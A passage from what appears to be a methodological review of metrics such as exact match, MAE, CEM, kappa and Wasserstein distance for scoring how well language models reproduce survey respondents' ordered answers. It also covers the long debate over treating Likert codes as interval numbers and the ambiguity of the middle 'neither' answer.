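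Their Closeness Evaluation Measure (CEM) has both properties, provided that every category occurs in the human data. It replaces the number of steps between two answers with the number of people whose answers lie between them. If the model answers $i$, the respondent answered $j$, and $n_k$ of the $N$ respondents chose category $k$, the closeness of the two answers is

$$\text{prox}(i,j) = -\log_2 \frac{\frac{1}{2}n_i + \sum_k n_k}{N}$$

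where the sum runs over the categories from the one next to $i$ up to and including $j$. It is empty when the answers match. CEM adds up the closeness of all the model's answers and divides by the total that a perfect model would get.

On the question about scarce jobs, 122 Americans answered "agree", 413 "neither" and 2,056 "disagree". If a model answers "neither" for someone who disagreed, the fraction is (413/2 + 2,056)/2,591 = 0.873, and the closeness is 0.20.

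| Model's answer | Respondent agreed | Respondent said neither | Respondent disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 5.41 | 2.45 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 2.98 | 3.65 | 0.20 |
| Disagree | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.33 |

A model that always answers "disagree" has an exact match of 79%, an MAE of 0.25 and a CEM of 0.65. Suppose a second model predicts every answer correctly except for 800 of the people who disagreed, for whom it answers "neither". Its exact match (69%) and MAE (0.31) are worse, but its CEM (0.81) is better because it correctly predicts the answers of the 535 people who gave less common answers, all of whom the first model gets wrong.

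As a third property, Amigó and colleagues require that a metric penalize errors about rare categories more than errors about common ones. CEM therefore depends on both the order of the answers and their rarity. If exact match rises while CEM falls, the order of the scale may not be the reason.

The larger problem is that the distance between two answers depends on who took the survey. Amigó and colleagues illustrate this with reviews of scientific papers. Among 402 reviews that mostly avoid the extremes, the closeness of "weak accept" and "weak reject" is 0.23. Among 376 reviews in which reviewers mostly take a clear stance, it is 4.38 because few reviews lie between the two, even though the words mean the same thing. Likewise, a researcher who compares a model's CEM across countries uses different distances for each country, and cannot tell from the scores alone whether a difference comes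 from the model or the distances.

### Checking a change against every possible spacing

A researcher can avoid choosing a spacing by looking at each cut-point separately. Let the crossing rate $e_k$ be the share of answers for which the model and the respondent are on opposite sides of cut-point $k$, and let $w_k$ be the width of that step. Since the distance between two answers is the total width of the steps between them,

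$$\text{average error} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} w_k e_k$$

When every step has a width of 1, the average error is the MAE. If a change lowers the crossing rate at every cut-point, the average error falls whatever the widths are. If the rate rises at even one cut-point, the average error rises once that step is wide enough compared with the others.

In the following example on a five-point scale, the change improves the model at the second cut-point but makes it worse at the first.

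| | Cut-point 1 | Cut-point 2 | Cut-point 3 | Cut-point 4 | Error, equal steps | Error, first step three times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The result flips when the first step is more than twice as wide as the second, because the crossing rate rises by 0.10 at the first step and falls by 0.20 at the second. The widths of the last two steps don't matter, so the researcher only has to judge whether such a ratio is plausible, which is easier than assigning a width to every step.

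Amigó and colleagues' worked example gives a mixed result on this test. Two systems sort 100 texts into negative, neutral and positive, and each gets 70 right. System A has crossing rates of 0.17 between negative and neutral and 0.24 between neutral and positive. System B has 0.19 and 0.17. With equal steps, B has the lower error, 0.36 against 0.41. B also scores better on CEM, 0.76 to 0.71. But A would be better if the step from negative to neutral were more than 3.5 times as wide as the step from neutral to positive.

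Exact match and ordinal distance can disagree about whether alignment improved, however the steps are spaced. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, each at the opposite end of a five-point scale from the respondent's answer. After a change, 40% are wrong, but each by only one step, with the errors divided equally among the four cut-points between adjacent options. Exact match falls from 80% to 60%. But at every cut-point, the share of model answers on the opposite side from the respondent's falls from 20% to 10%, so the average error halves under any spacing.

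The same test works for whole answer distributions, with the gap between the people's and the model's cumulative shares in place of the crossing rate. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) writes the Wasserstein distance with a separate width for each step, then sets all the widths to 1. In the earlier example where the Wasserstein distance rose while the nominal divergences fell, the change narrowed the gap at the third cut-point from 0.15 to 0.10 and widened each of the other three from 0 to 0.10. The Wasserstein distance would have fallen too only if the third step were more than six times as wide as each of the others, so that reversal depends very little on equal steps.

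The test needs the full table of model answers against human answers, or both distributions. An average error alone is not enough.

### What other ordinal scores assume

Studies also use scores that give credit for close answers or correct order without averaging the number of steps between predicted and actual answers. Suppose four people answer 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. The three models below have the same MAE.

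| Model's four answers | MAE | Exact match | Within one step | Linear weighted kappa | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 0% | 100% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.0 | 25% | 75% | 0 | Undefined |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Within-one accuracy is the share of answers no more than one step from the reference. It doesn't require step widths, but it counts every one-step miss as correct and every longer miss as equally wrong. On Galarnyk and colleagues' options, it would treat an error of 35 points the same as one of 12.5. On a three-point question, a model that always chooses the middle answer scores 100%.

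Weighted kappa compares the model's average error with the error expected if its answers had the same frequencies but no connection to the respondents' answers:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average error}}{\text{average error expected by chance}}$$

A model that gives everyone the same answer scores 0 on weighted kappa, which is useful because such a model can have a low MAE. Linear kappa counts the steps between answers and quadratic kappa squares them, so both assume equal steps unless the researcher supplies other weights. Kappa's chance level depends on how often the model uses each answer, so a change that spreads the model's answers out can raise kappa even though MAE grows.

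With a rank correlation such as Spearman's or Kendall's, a model that predicts one step too high for every respondent gets a perfect score without matching any of their answers. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so renumbering the categories without changing their order leaves it unchanged, although *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) counts it among the measures that assume uniform spacing. Because each score misses something, *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports exact match, Spearman's correlation and MAE together.

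Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, has an ordinal version that resembles CEM. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of language models as judges, explains that this version counts the ratings between two categories, plus half of the ratings in the two categories themselves, and then squares the total. When a researcher uses alpha to compare a model with people, the count includes the model's answers as well as theirs. Changing the model therefore also changes the distances used to judge it.

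For distributions, the computer scientist Tetsuya Sakai proposed Root Normalised Order-aware Divergence (RNOD). If $p_j$ is the people's share of category $j$ and $q_j$ the model's, and people used all $K$ categories, then

$$\text{RNOD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} |i-j|\,(q_j-p_j)^2}$$

On a five-point scale, the weights $|i-j|$, which are meant to penalise distant errors, add up to a fixed weight for each category: 10 for each end, 7 for categories 2 and 4, and 6 for the middle. RNOD is therefore computed from a weighted sum of squared errors and doesn't measure how far answers are misplaced. A model that puts 10% of its answers in category 1 instead of 2 gets a higher RNOD than one that puts 10% in category 2 instead of 4, although the second error spans two steps rather than one. In the earlier five-answer example, RNOD falls from 0.121 to 0.100, which agrees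 with the nominal divergences and disagrees with the Wasserstein distance.

*On Variants of Root Normalised Order-aware Divergence* (Sakai, 2022) also tests RNOD2, a version that replaces the number of steps with the share of people between the two categories. The paper also says the Wasserstein distance does not assume equal steps, but the formula it gives adds up the gaps at all cut-points with the same weight, which amounts to assuming equal steps.

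### How the choice of measure changes rankings

Amigó and colleagues tested each measure by how well improvements on it correlated with simultaneous improvements in accuracy, Kendall's correlation and mutual information, which measures how much a system's answers reveal about the true ones. On 50 simulated systems with 11 categories, this correlation was 0.91 for CEM, 0.89 for mean squared error, 0.84 for MAE and 0.81 for accuracy. On six real data sets with three categories each, CEM came first in four and within 0.01 of first in the other two. However, none of the three reference measures counts distance, and a different set might have put a different measure first, as Sakai (2021) points out in *Evaluating Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Classification and Ordinal Quantification*.

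Sakai compared how nine measures rank the systems entered in two competitions to classify tweet sentiment on a five-point scale. One competition had 12 systems and the other had 20, which makes 66 and 190 pairs of systems. The number of pairs that two measures rank in opposite order can be calculated from the Kendall correlations he reports.

| Measures compared | Opposite order, 2016 (of 66) | Opposite order, 2017 (of 190) |
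|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and MAE | 4 | 13 |
| MAE and macro-averaged MAE | 34 | 49 |
| Accuracy and linear weighted kappa | 32 | 51 |
| Accuracy and CEM | 21 | 27 |
| Alpha with equal steps and ordinal alpha | 0 | 1 |

Macro-averaged MAE averages the error within each true category and then averages the results, so rare categories count as much as common ones. In 2016 a system that labelled every tweet neutral came first on ordinary MAE but tenth of 12 on the macro-averaged version.

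Accuracy and MAE disagreed on only 6 or 7% of pairs. Whether a measure adjusts for common answers mattered far more. Replacing equal steps with distances based on frequency made almost no difference to alpha's rankings, which supports Sakai's view that the equal-step assumption is not a practical problem. But this comparison covers only two spacings and uses tweets rather than survey answers. Chen, Courtland and colleagues (2021), in *Error-Sensitive Evaluation for Ordinal Target Variables*, found a clearer split between types of model. On some data sets ordinary classifiers were more accurate than models trained to respect the order, but the order-trained models had smaller errors on all of them.

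Sakai also split the tweet topics in half 1,000 times and checked how similarly each measure ranked the systems on the two halves. The average Kendall correlation for ordinal alpha was 0.96 in 2016 and 0.91 in 2017. For CEM it was 0.81 and 0.87, so Sakai did not confirm Amigó and colleagues' finding that CEM's rankings are especially stable. He recommends linear weighted kappa, or ordinal alpha when some systems always give the same answer. *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (2025) cites both papers as evidence that linear weighted kappa is the best measure overall, but Amigó and colleagues left weighted kappa out of their experiments.

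For distributions, Sakai's 2022 paper averages results over eight data sets. RNOD and RNOD2 ranked systems very similarly (Kendall correlation 0.961), so the equal-step assumption again made little difference. RNOD was also close to total variation (0.952), as its formula would suggest, while the Wasserstein distance differed more from both (0.792 and 0.791). When Sakai split the data, RNOD's rankings were more stable than those of the Wasserstein distance (average correlations of 0.813 and 0.768). Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence were slightly more stable still, even though they ignore order, so stability is not evidence that a measure captures distance.

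*PersonaEdit* (Huang, Chen and Yen, 2026) applies three of these measures to opinion questions. The paper tests three ways to make Llama-3.1-8B answer like each of 30 OpinionQA respondents: adding demographic facts to the prompt, adding three of the respondent's answers to similar questions to the prompt, and editing the model's weights with 200 of the respondent's answers. These are the results for questions with ordered options.

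| Method | Exact match | Macro-averaged MAE | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 35.5% | 1.073 | 0.5356 |
| Demographic facts | 38.5% | 1.095 | 0.5377 |
| Similar answers | 41.5% | 1.084 | 0.5370 |
| Facts and similar answers | 42.5% | 1.107 | 0.5350 |
| Edited weights | 43.0% | 1.067 | 0.5382 |

Adding both demographic facts and similar answers raised exact match by 7 percentage points, more than in any of the whole-sample reversals described earlier, yet the macro-averaged error also rose. Macro-averaging gives extra weight to rare answers, so ordinary MAE, which Huang and colleagues don't report, might not have risen. CEM also got worse, but it fell by only 0.0006. When either demographic facts or similar answers were added alone, the macro-averaged error got worse and CEM got slightly better. Only editing the model's weights improved all three scores compared with the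 unmodified model.

Ordinal measures can disagree even when they all assume equal steps. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 predict how 2,915 survey respondents answered a five-point question on whether the government should reduce income differences. All the personas included demographic facts. Some also had an invented life story, three psychological traits guessed by a model, or three traits chosen with the help of published studies (the MetaPersona method).

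| Persona | MAE | Within one step | Quadratic weighted kappa | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.884 | 80.2% | **0.170** | 0.416 |
| Life story | 0.881 | 80.9% | 0.157 | 0.444 |
| Guessed traits | 0.978 | 74.9% | 0.116 | **0.360** |
| MetaPersona | **0.863** | **81.0%** | 0.110 | 0.524 |

MetaPersona has the smallest mean absolute error (MAE) but the lowest kappa and the largest Wasserstein distance. Guessed traits give the best match to the population's distribution but the worst individual predictions. MAE, quadratic kappa and the Wasserstein distance all use the same equally spaced codes here, so unequal steps cannot explain why they rank the personas differently. The measures differ in whether they compare individuals or populations, how heavily they penalise large errors, and whether they correct for chance. Ye and colleagues don't report exact match for this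 question. All the kappas are low, so none of the personas produced predictions that distinguished well between respondents.

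## The dispute over treating ordered answers as numbers

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between the numeric codes of ordered answers. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether researchers should average such codes. Most of the argument concerns group averages and significance tests, so only part of it applies to the distance between a model's answer and a person's.

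### Which statistics a scale permits

The rule against averaging ordered answers goes back to *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years without agreeing on whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. Stevens proposed that measurement takes several forms, which differ in which changes a researcher can make to the numbers without losing information.

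For Stevens, a statistic suits a scale if every change of codes that the scale allows preserves it. A nominal scale allows any change that keeps different categories on different codes, and such changes preserve counts and the most common category. An ordinal scale allows only changes that keep the order, which also preserve the median and percentiles. An interval scale allows only multiplying all the codes by a positive constant and adding another constant, which also preserves comparisons of means.

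Suppose three people answer 3, 3 and 3 on a five-point item, and three others answer 1, 2 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.67. If the top answer were coded 9 instead of 5, the order of the answers would be the same, but the second group's average would rise to 4, above the first group's. The medians, 3 and 2, would not change. Amigó and colleagues' requirement of ordinal invariance, which exact match meets and MAE does not, applies Stevens's criterion to evaluation scores.

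Stevens was less strict than many who later cited him. He wrote that most scales in psychology are ordinal and that the mean "ought not to be used" with them, but he added that outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose, because it often leads to fruitful results. He considered the mean of an ordinal scale wrong to the extent that the scale's intervals are unequal. He also listed rank correlation among the statistics for interval scales because it treats successive ranks as equally far apart, although by his own criterion it suits an ordinal scale.

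### Football numbers and raffle tickets

The best-known attack on the rule is a comic story by Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A retired professor, who used to teach that averaging test scores is wrong, sells football players their shirt numbers from a vending machine. The first-year students complain that their 1,600 numbers are too low. When a statistician averages the numbers, the professor protests that they are nominal, since they only identify players. The statistician replies that arithmetic works the same way on numbers wherever they came from.

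The numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the students' numbers have a mean of 50.3. The gap is a quarter of a standard deviation, and multiplying that by the square root of 1,600 gives a test statistic of 10. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the probability of a value this large in a random sample is below 1 in 100. The professor then draws more than a billion samples himself, and only two have means as far from 54.3 as the students' sample.

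Lord showed that the arithmetic of sampling works for any set of numbers, whatever they label. In *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) argue that this does not refute Stevens. The statistician concluded that someone had biased the machine towards low numbers, which is a claim about the machine rather than the players. Zand Scholten and Borsboom prove that the mean measures this bias on an interval scale. They also point to a reply Lord published in 1954, which had been cited only three times when they wrote. In it, Lord accepted that researchers should use nonparametric statistics, such as tests based on ranks, when they want a conclusion about an ordinal property that doesn't depend on the choice of codes.

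Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue more broadly that the type of scale is not a property of the data. They describe a reception where guests received numbered raffle tickets in order of arrival and the winning number was 126. One guest compared it with her own ticket to see whether she had won, which is a nominal use. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats the number as a count. One author, holding ticket 56, realised that he had come too early to win, which uses only the order.

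They also quote the psychologist Louis Guttman: "Permission is not required in data analysis." Guttman wanted researchers to choose a loss function, a rule for how bad each error is, and then minimise it. Exact match and MAE each correspond to a loss function. Choosing MAE means treating one error of two steps as equally bad as two errors of one step. A researcher can defend that choice without claiming that the scale is interval.

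Whether MAE needs equal intervals therefore depends on what a researcher concludes from it. Saying that a model's answers are on average 0.9 printed options away from people's only requires counting options, so it assumes nothing about intervals. The sizes of the steps between options matter if the researcher concludes that the model's opinions have moved closer to people's, which is usually what alignment researchers want to show. Neither Lord nor Velleman and Wilkinson provide those sizes.

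Velleman and Wilkinson cite the statistician John Tukey, who considered measurements with small calibration errors. Strictly, these are no longer on an interval scale, but treating them only as ranks would discard much of their information. The same reasoning favours MAE on questions whose steps are roughly equal. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) likewise advises researchers to check whether the assumptions of their analysis are plausible instead of following Stevens's list.

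### What the robustness studies tested

The dispute resumed in medical education when Jamieson (2004), in *Likert Scales*, criticised researchers who reported means and standard deviations of Likert answers without defending the assumption of equal intervals. She recommended the median or mode, with nonparametric tests. Paraphrasing an earlier paper, she wrote that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half". She added that Likert answers are often skewed or polarised, which can cause problems even if the intervals are equal.

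Carifio and Perla (2008), in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, replied that her view ignored decades of evidence. They cited simulations of the F-test, which checks whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain. When groups have equal averages, a test at the 5% level should give a false positive in about 5% of samples. In the simulations, the F-test stayed close to its intended false-positive rate even when the data broke its assumptions, unless the groups' variances were very unequal. Norman (2010) made a similar case, and Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, cite him as a defender of such tests for Likert data.

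This evidence supports using ordinary confidence intervals for changes in MAE in alignment research. MAE is the average number of steps between a model's answer and a person's, and over thousands of answers that average varies predictably from sample to sample. The intervals are therefore usually sound if they account for many answers coming from the same respondent. But the simulations take the answer codes as given. They test whether a difference in average codes is larger than chance, not whether it reflects a difference in opinion.

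Even if correlations are robust to the choice of codes, a comparison of average errors may not be, because it can depend on a single step of the scale, whereas a correlation depends on the whole scale. Suppose the step from 4 to 5 is really twice as wide as the others, so that the correct codes are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If all five answers are equally common, the usual codes have a correlation of 0.986 with the correct ones, so most correlations would hardly change. Now suppose that, on 100 answers, one model confuses 4 with 5 in 30 of them and another confuses 1 with 2 in 40. With the usual codes, the first model has the lower average error, 0.30 against 0.40. With the correct codes, its error rises to 0.60, while the second model's stays at 0.40.

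Carifio and Perla also argue that the sum of at least eight related items behaves like an interval scale, just as a molecule has properties that its atoms lack. They say that researchers should analyse a single item only "very rarely". Most alignment studies don't use such sums. Studies based on the World Values Survey mostly score single questions, and even the six cultural dimensions that Cao and colleagues compared with ChatGPT's combine only four questions each on average.

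Those who favor treating ordered answers as numbers also argue that nonparametric tests are less powerful, meaning that they miss more real differences. The evidence on this is mixed. Schnuerch and colleagues cite a comparison on Likert data by Nanna and Sawilowsky in which a nonparametric rank test had more power than the t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, and controlled false positives better.

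### How the higher group can get the lower average

A more serious challenge to averaging came from Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They looked up every article that mentioned "Likert" in three leading psychology journals. All those that analysed ordinal data, 68 articles according to the online tutorial *Ordinal Models*, treated the codes as numbers. Liddell and Kruschke then showed that this practice can produce three kinds of error:

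- In a false alarm, two groups have the same average opinion but clearly different average answers.
- In a miss, the average opinions differ but the average answers are the same.
- In an inversion, the group with the higher average opinion has the lower average answer.

"Average opinion" here means the average on a latent (unobserved) scale. Liddell and Kruschke use the ordered-probit model to connect this scale to the printed answers, as follows.

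1. Each person's opinion is a point on a continuous line. Within a group, these points follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. The cut-points between the answers have positions $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \dots < \tau_{K-1}$ on the line. They are usually the same for all groups, because everyone sees the same answer options.
3. A person gives answer $k$ if their opinion lies between $\tau_{k-1}$ and $\tau_k$. The lowest answer covers everything below $\tau_1$, and the highest everything above $\tau_{K-1}$.

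If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, the share of the group that gives answer $k$ is

$$P(k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1}-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

with $\tau_0 = -\infty$ and $\tau_K = \infty$. Software then finds the values of $\tau$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that best fit the observed shares. The zero and the unit of the line are arbitrary, so the researcher fixes them in advance. With one group and five answers, the model can reproduce any set of shares and so cannot fail. With two groups, it has six free values to account for eight independent shares, so a poor fit is possible.

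An inversion can occur even when the steps are equal. Suppose the cut-points are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Group A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while Group B has a higher mean of 1.2 and a much larger standard deviation of 2.

| Group | Latent mean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 15.7% | 68.3% | 15.9% | 4.00 |
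| B | 1.2 | 8.9% | 10.9% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 44.0% | 3.79 |

Group B has the higher mean opinion but the lower average answer, because the scale stops at 5. Many people in group B have opinions far above the top cut-point, but they answer 5, the same as someone just above it. People with opinions far below the mean can still give much lower answers, which pulls the average down.

This matters for studies that compare a model's average answer with a country's, such as those by Libovický and by Abels and colleagues. If group A were a model's simulated respondents and group B a country's population, the model would have a higher average answer than the country but a lower latent mean. A model could also match a country's average answer and still have a different latent mean.

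For MAE, which compares answers one pair at a time, the problem is in the end categories. In group A, people who answer 4 have an average latent opinion of 1.00, and those who answer 5 average 1.76. In group B, the averages are 1.00 and 2.99. The step from 4 to 5 is therefore 2.6 times as long in group B, although both groups used the same cut-points. A researcher who compares a model's MAE across groups treats the two steps as equal.

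Summing several items does not necessarily help. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging across multiple ordinal measurements "does not solve or even ameliorate these problems", contrary to what Carifio and Perla's argument suggests. If every item compresses opinions at the same end of the scale, the sum compresses them too.

### Film ratings and happiness scales

In the blog post *Which movie is rated better* (2017), Kruschke fitted an ordered-probit model to real star ratings of 30 films. The films shared one set of cut-points, but each had its own latent mean and standard deviation. Two films with nearly equal average stars had very different latent means. In another pair, the film with the significantly higher average had the significantly lower latent mean.

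That comparison set a Bayesian ordinal model against ordinary t-tests, so the statistical method could have contributed to the difference. A follow-up, *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), therefore analysed the star ratings as numbers with a Bayesian model of the same structure. The order of the films still differed considerably between the two models. For example, the ordinal model put film 10 well above film 26, while the numerical model put film 10 below film 26. The ordinal model also reproduced the ratings much more closely.

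A better fit to the ratings does not prove that film 10 is better liked. Readers of the first post asked whether online ratings come from a single normal distribution, and pointed out that the model assumes all raters use the stars in the same way. Kruschke replied that a useful model need not be correct and that this one described the data far better than the alternative. But the latent mean depends on the assumed shape of the distribution as well as on the fit.

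The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made this objection in 2019 against research on happiness, which often compares groups by their answers on scales such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Researchers can't tell from such answers how the latent scale is spaced, so they can stretch one part of it and compress another. If they move the cut-points to match, the model predicts exactly the same answers.

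Replacing every latent value $x$ in the example above with $-e^{-x/2}$ keeps the order of all opinions but spreads out the low ones and squeezes the high ones together. The latent means become −0.63 for group A and −0.90 for group B, so group A now has the higher mean. No survey data could show which scale is right, because both imply the same table of answers. Liddell and Kruschke's inversions are therefore errors if opinions are normally distributed on the scale that matters, and otherwise disagreements between two ways of assigning numbers. This argument does not support the printed codes, which are only another way of assigning numbers.

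Defenders of numerical happiness scores have answered with evidence about behaviour. In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald analysed surveys that followed people over time in three countries. They reported that people who gave lower satisfaction ratings were more likely to leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood later, and that the relationship was close to a straight line. If each step down the scale raises the chance of leaving by a similar amount, the steps are about equal for predicting that behaviour. The finding concerns people's ratings of their own lives and may not extend to agreement with statements about jobs or religion.

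### Assumptions behind ordinal methods

Using ranks instead of averages still requires assumptions. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, a statistician's blog post, points out that an order for individual answers does not determine an order for groups of answers. If a change moves some people up the scale and others down, someone has to decide how to weigh the gains against the losses. The Mann-Whitney test, a common rank test, in effect compares groups by how often a random member of one gives a higher answer than a random member of the other. These comparisons can be circular, with group A ranking above group B, B above C, and C above A.

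| Group | Answers |
|---|---|
| A | Everyone answers 3 |
| B | 60% answer 4, 40% answer 1 |
| C | 40% answer 5, 60% answer 2 |

A random member of B gives a higher answer than a random member of A 60% of the time, and a random member of C gives a higher answer than a random member of B 64% of the time. Yet a random member of A gives a higher answer than a random member of C 60% of the time. Comparing average codes cannot produce such a cycle, because each group has a single average, but averaging requires fixing the distance between adjacent answers.

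Schnuerch and colleagues recommend checking first whether such a trade-off exists. In one of their invented examples, 100 Marines and 100 college students report how often they feel sad.

| Group | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| College students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

When the answers are coded from 1 to 5, the Marines average 2.75 and the students 3.62, which suggests that the students are sadder. But 30 Marines are always sad, compared with 20 students, and neither the averages nor a rank test would reveal this. If one group had at least as many people as the other at or below every answer, no increasing set of codes could reverse the order of the averages. Economists call this condition stochastic dominance. The earlier check on cut-points applies the same idea to two sets of errors.

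Their statistical method compares four explanations of the data: the groups have the same distribution, one is shifted by a constant amount on the latent scale, one dominates the other without a constant shift, or neither dominates. An average is a fair summary of the difference only in the second and third cases. In the table of groups A and B above, neither group dominates, because group A has fewer people at or below 1, 2 and 3 but more at or below 4. A researcher who ran this check would have known not to rely on the averages.

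### Ratings of generated text

The way researchers analyse ordered answers also affects how often they detect real differences. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) studies experiments in which people rate computer-generated text for qualities such as fluency. It cites a review finding that up to 84% of recent papers in this field that used Likert scales treated the answers as interval data.

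They fitted ordered-probit models to existing sets of ratings to estimate how much raters and texts vary and how far apart the cut-points are. They then used these values to simulate experiments comparing two systems. They varied the number of texts per system (50, 100 or 500), the number of ratings per text (3 or 10), the amount of variation, and the true difference between the systems, which ranged from a quarter of the distance between adjacent cut-points to the full distance. They ran 100 simulations of each combination and analysed the data from each one twice, once treating the ratings as numbers and once using an ordered-probit model. Both analyses allowed for generous or harsh raters and for easy or difficult texts.

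The ordinal analysis was more likely than the numerical analysis to detect the true difference in every setting, especially when the difference was small or the ratings varied a lot. With 50 texts, it detected the difference about as often as the numerical analysis did with 100. In the real data, 9 of the 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of the distance between cut-points. A study with 100 texts and three ratings each would need the ordinal analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, unless the ratings varied little.

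The simulations somewhat favour the ordinal analysis, because Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings from the same kind of model that it assumes. Real ratings might fit that model less well. The results still weaken Carifio and Perla's claim that treating answers as ordinal reduces statistical power. That claim was about rank tests, not models of this kind. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting such models with free software, so the extra effort is modest.

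For studies of alignment, the results are relevant to whether a researcher can detect a real change in answers, but they do not show how to score a single wrong answer. Step widths based on the cut-points estimated by an ordered-probit model are not clearly better than those implied by the printed codes, because the lowest and highest answers have no outer boundary, and the average opinion behind them depends on the group, as in the example above. The estimated widths also depend on assuming a normal distribution.

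### Keeping the order without equal intervals

The objections to assuming equal intervals apply to reading MAE as a distance between opinions, but not to using the order of the answers. Stevens allowed medians and percentiles for ordinal scales, and Jamieson recommended the median and rank tests, all of which use the order. Exact match meets Stevens's criterion because it uses less information than the scale contains, but that alone doesn't make it the better score.

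Exact match also implicitly treats any two different answers as equally far apart. This is impossible for three answers on a line, because the distance from "agree" to "disagree" includes both the distance from "agree" to "neither" and the distance from "neither" to "disagree". Assuming equal steps between neighboring answers may be a poor approximation for a particular question, but assuming equal distances between all answers is certainly wrong if opinions lie along a line.

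Exact match can still be the right loss function, in Guttman's sense, when a near miss is worth no more in practice than a distant one. Measuring whether a model's opinions have moved closer to people's requires a score that uses the order of the answers. Researchers can test the result against other spacings between answers or choose a score that avoids fixed intervals. Using the order assumes that the answers are printed in sequence along a single range of opinion, which is not true of every survey question.

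## When an ordered scale behaves like a set of categories

Some people choose "neither agree nor disagree" because they have never thought about the subject. Their answer is not halfway between agreement and disagreement, so a model that answers "agree" for them is not one step away from their opinion. The best argument for exact match is that it requires no assumption about where the middle answer lies.

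### What people mean by the middle answer

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, asked people why they had chosen the middle answer. In 2008, interviewers in Britain asked each of 3,113 people one of three five-point questions, selected at random. The questions covered satisfaction with the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology to Britain, and whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers. Anyone who chose the "neither" answer then said whether they had no opinion on the issue or an opinion "right in the middle". People who rejected both descriptions explained their choice in their own words, and coders classified the explanations.

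| Question | Chose "neither" | Had no opinion | Were neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 312 | 79% | 18% |
| Nanotechnology | 125 | 84% | 13% |
| Genetically modified food | 289 | 69% | 26% |

On the European Commission question, 46% of these hidden "don't knows" were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of the people who said "don't know" straight away. Sturgis and colleagues conclude that people who feel they ought to have an opinion use the middle answer to avoid admitting that they don't. In a second survey, printing "don't know" on the answer card barely changed the share who chose "neither" on this question, which was 24% with the option and 25% without it. Offering the option could also discourage people from working out an opinion they do hold. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002)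 set out to test this possibility.

Hidden "don't knows" can change which model looks better. On the European Commission question, 735 people answered on the scale: 11 were very satisfied, 130 fairly satisfied, 312 neither, 142 fairly dissatisfied and 140 very dissatisfied. The table compares two models, each of which predicts a single answer for everyone, first on all 735 people and then without the 246 who chose "neither" but had no opinion.

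| Model's answer | Exact match, all | Exact match, 246 removed | MAE, all | MAE, 246 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | 13% | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| Fairly dissatisfied | 19% | 29% | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The removal changes "neither" from the better answer to the worse one on both scores. Exact match therefore has the same problem. It doesn't place the middle answer on a scale, but it gives a model full credit when its neutral answer matches the "neither" of a person who has no opinion.

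Sturgis and colleagues deliberately chose obscure topics, so hidden "don't knows" are probably rarer on a familiar question such as the one about scarce jobs. The middle answer can also mean "it depends" or "I do not understand the statement", according to *If Gordon Allport was right*, a critique of personality scales. *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation* describes a trial of a German questionnaire about patients' treatment by hospital staff. Some patients objected to the middle label "undecided". One said that he had a clear opinion, and another that some of the staff acted one way and some another. The researchers changed the label to "partly". A mixed opinion belongs between agreement and disagreement, so the label can determine whether the middle answer falls between them.

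### Direction, strength and personal style

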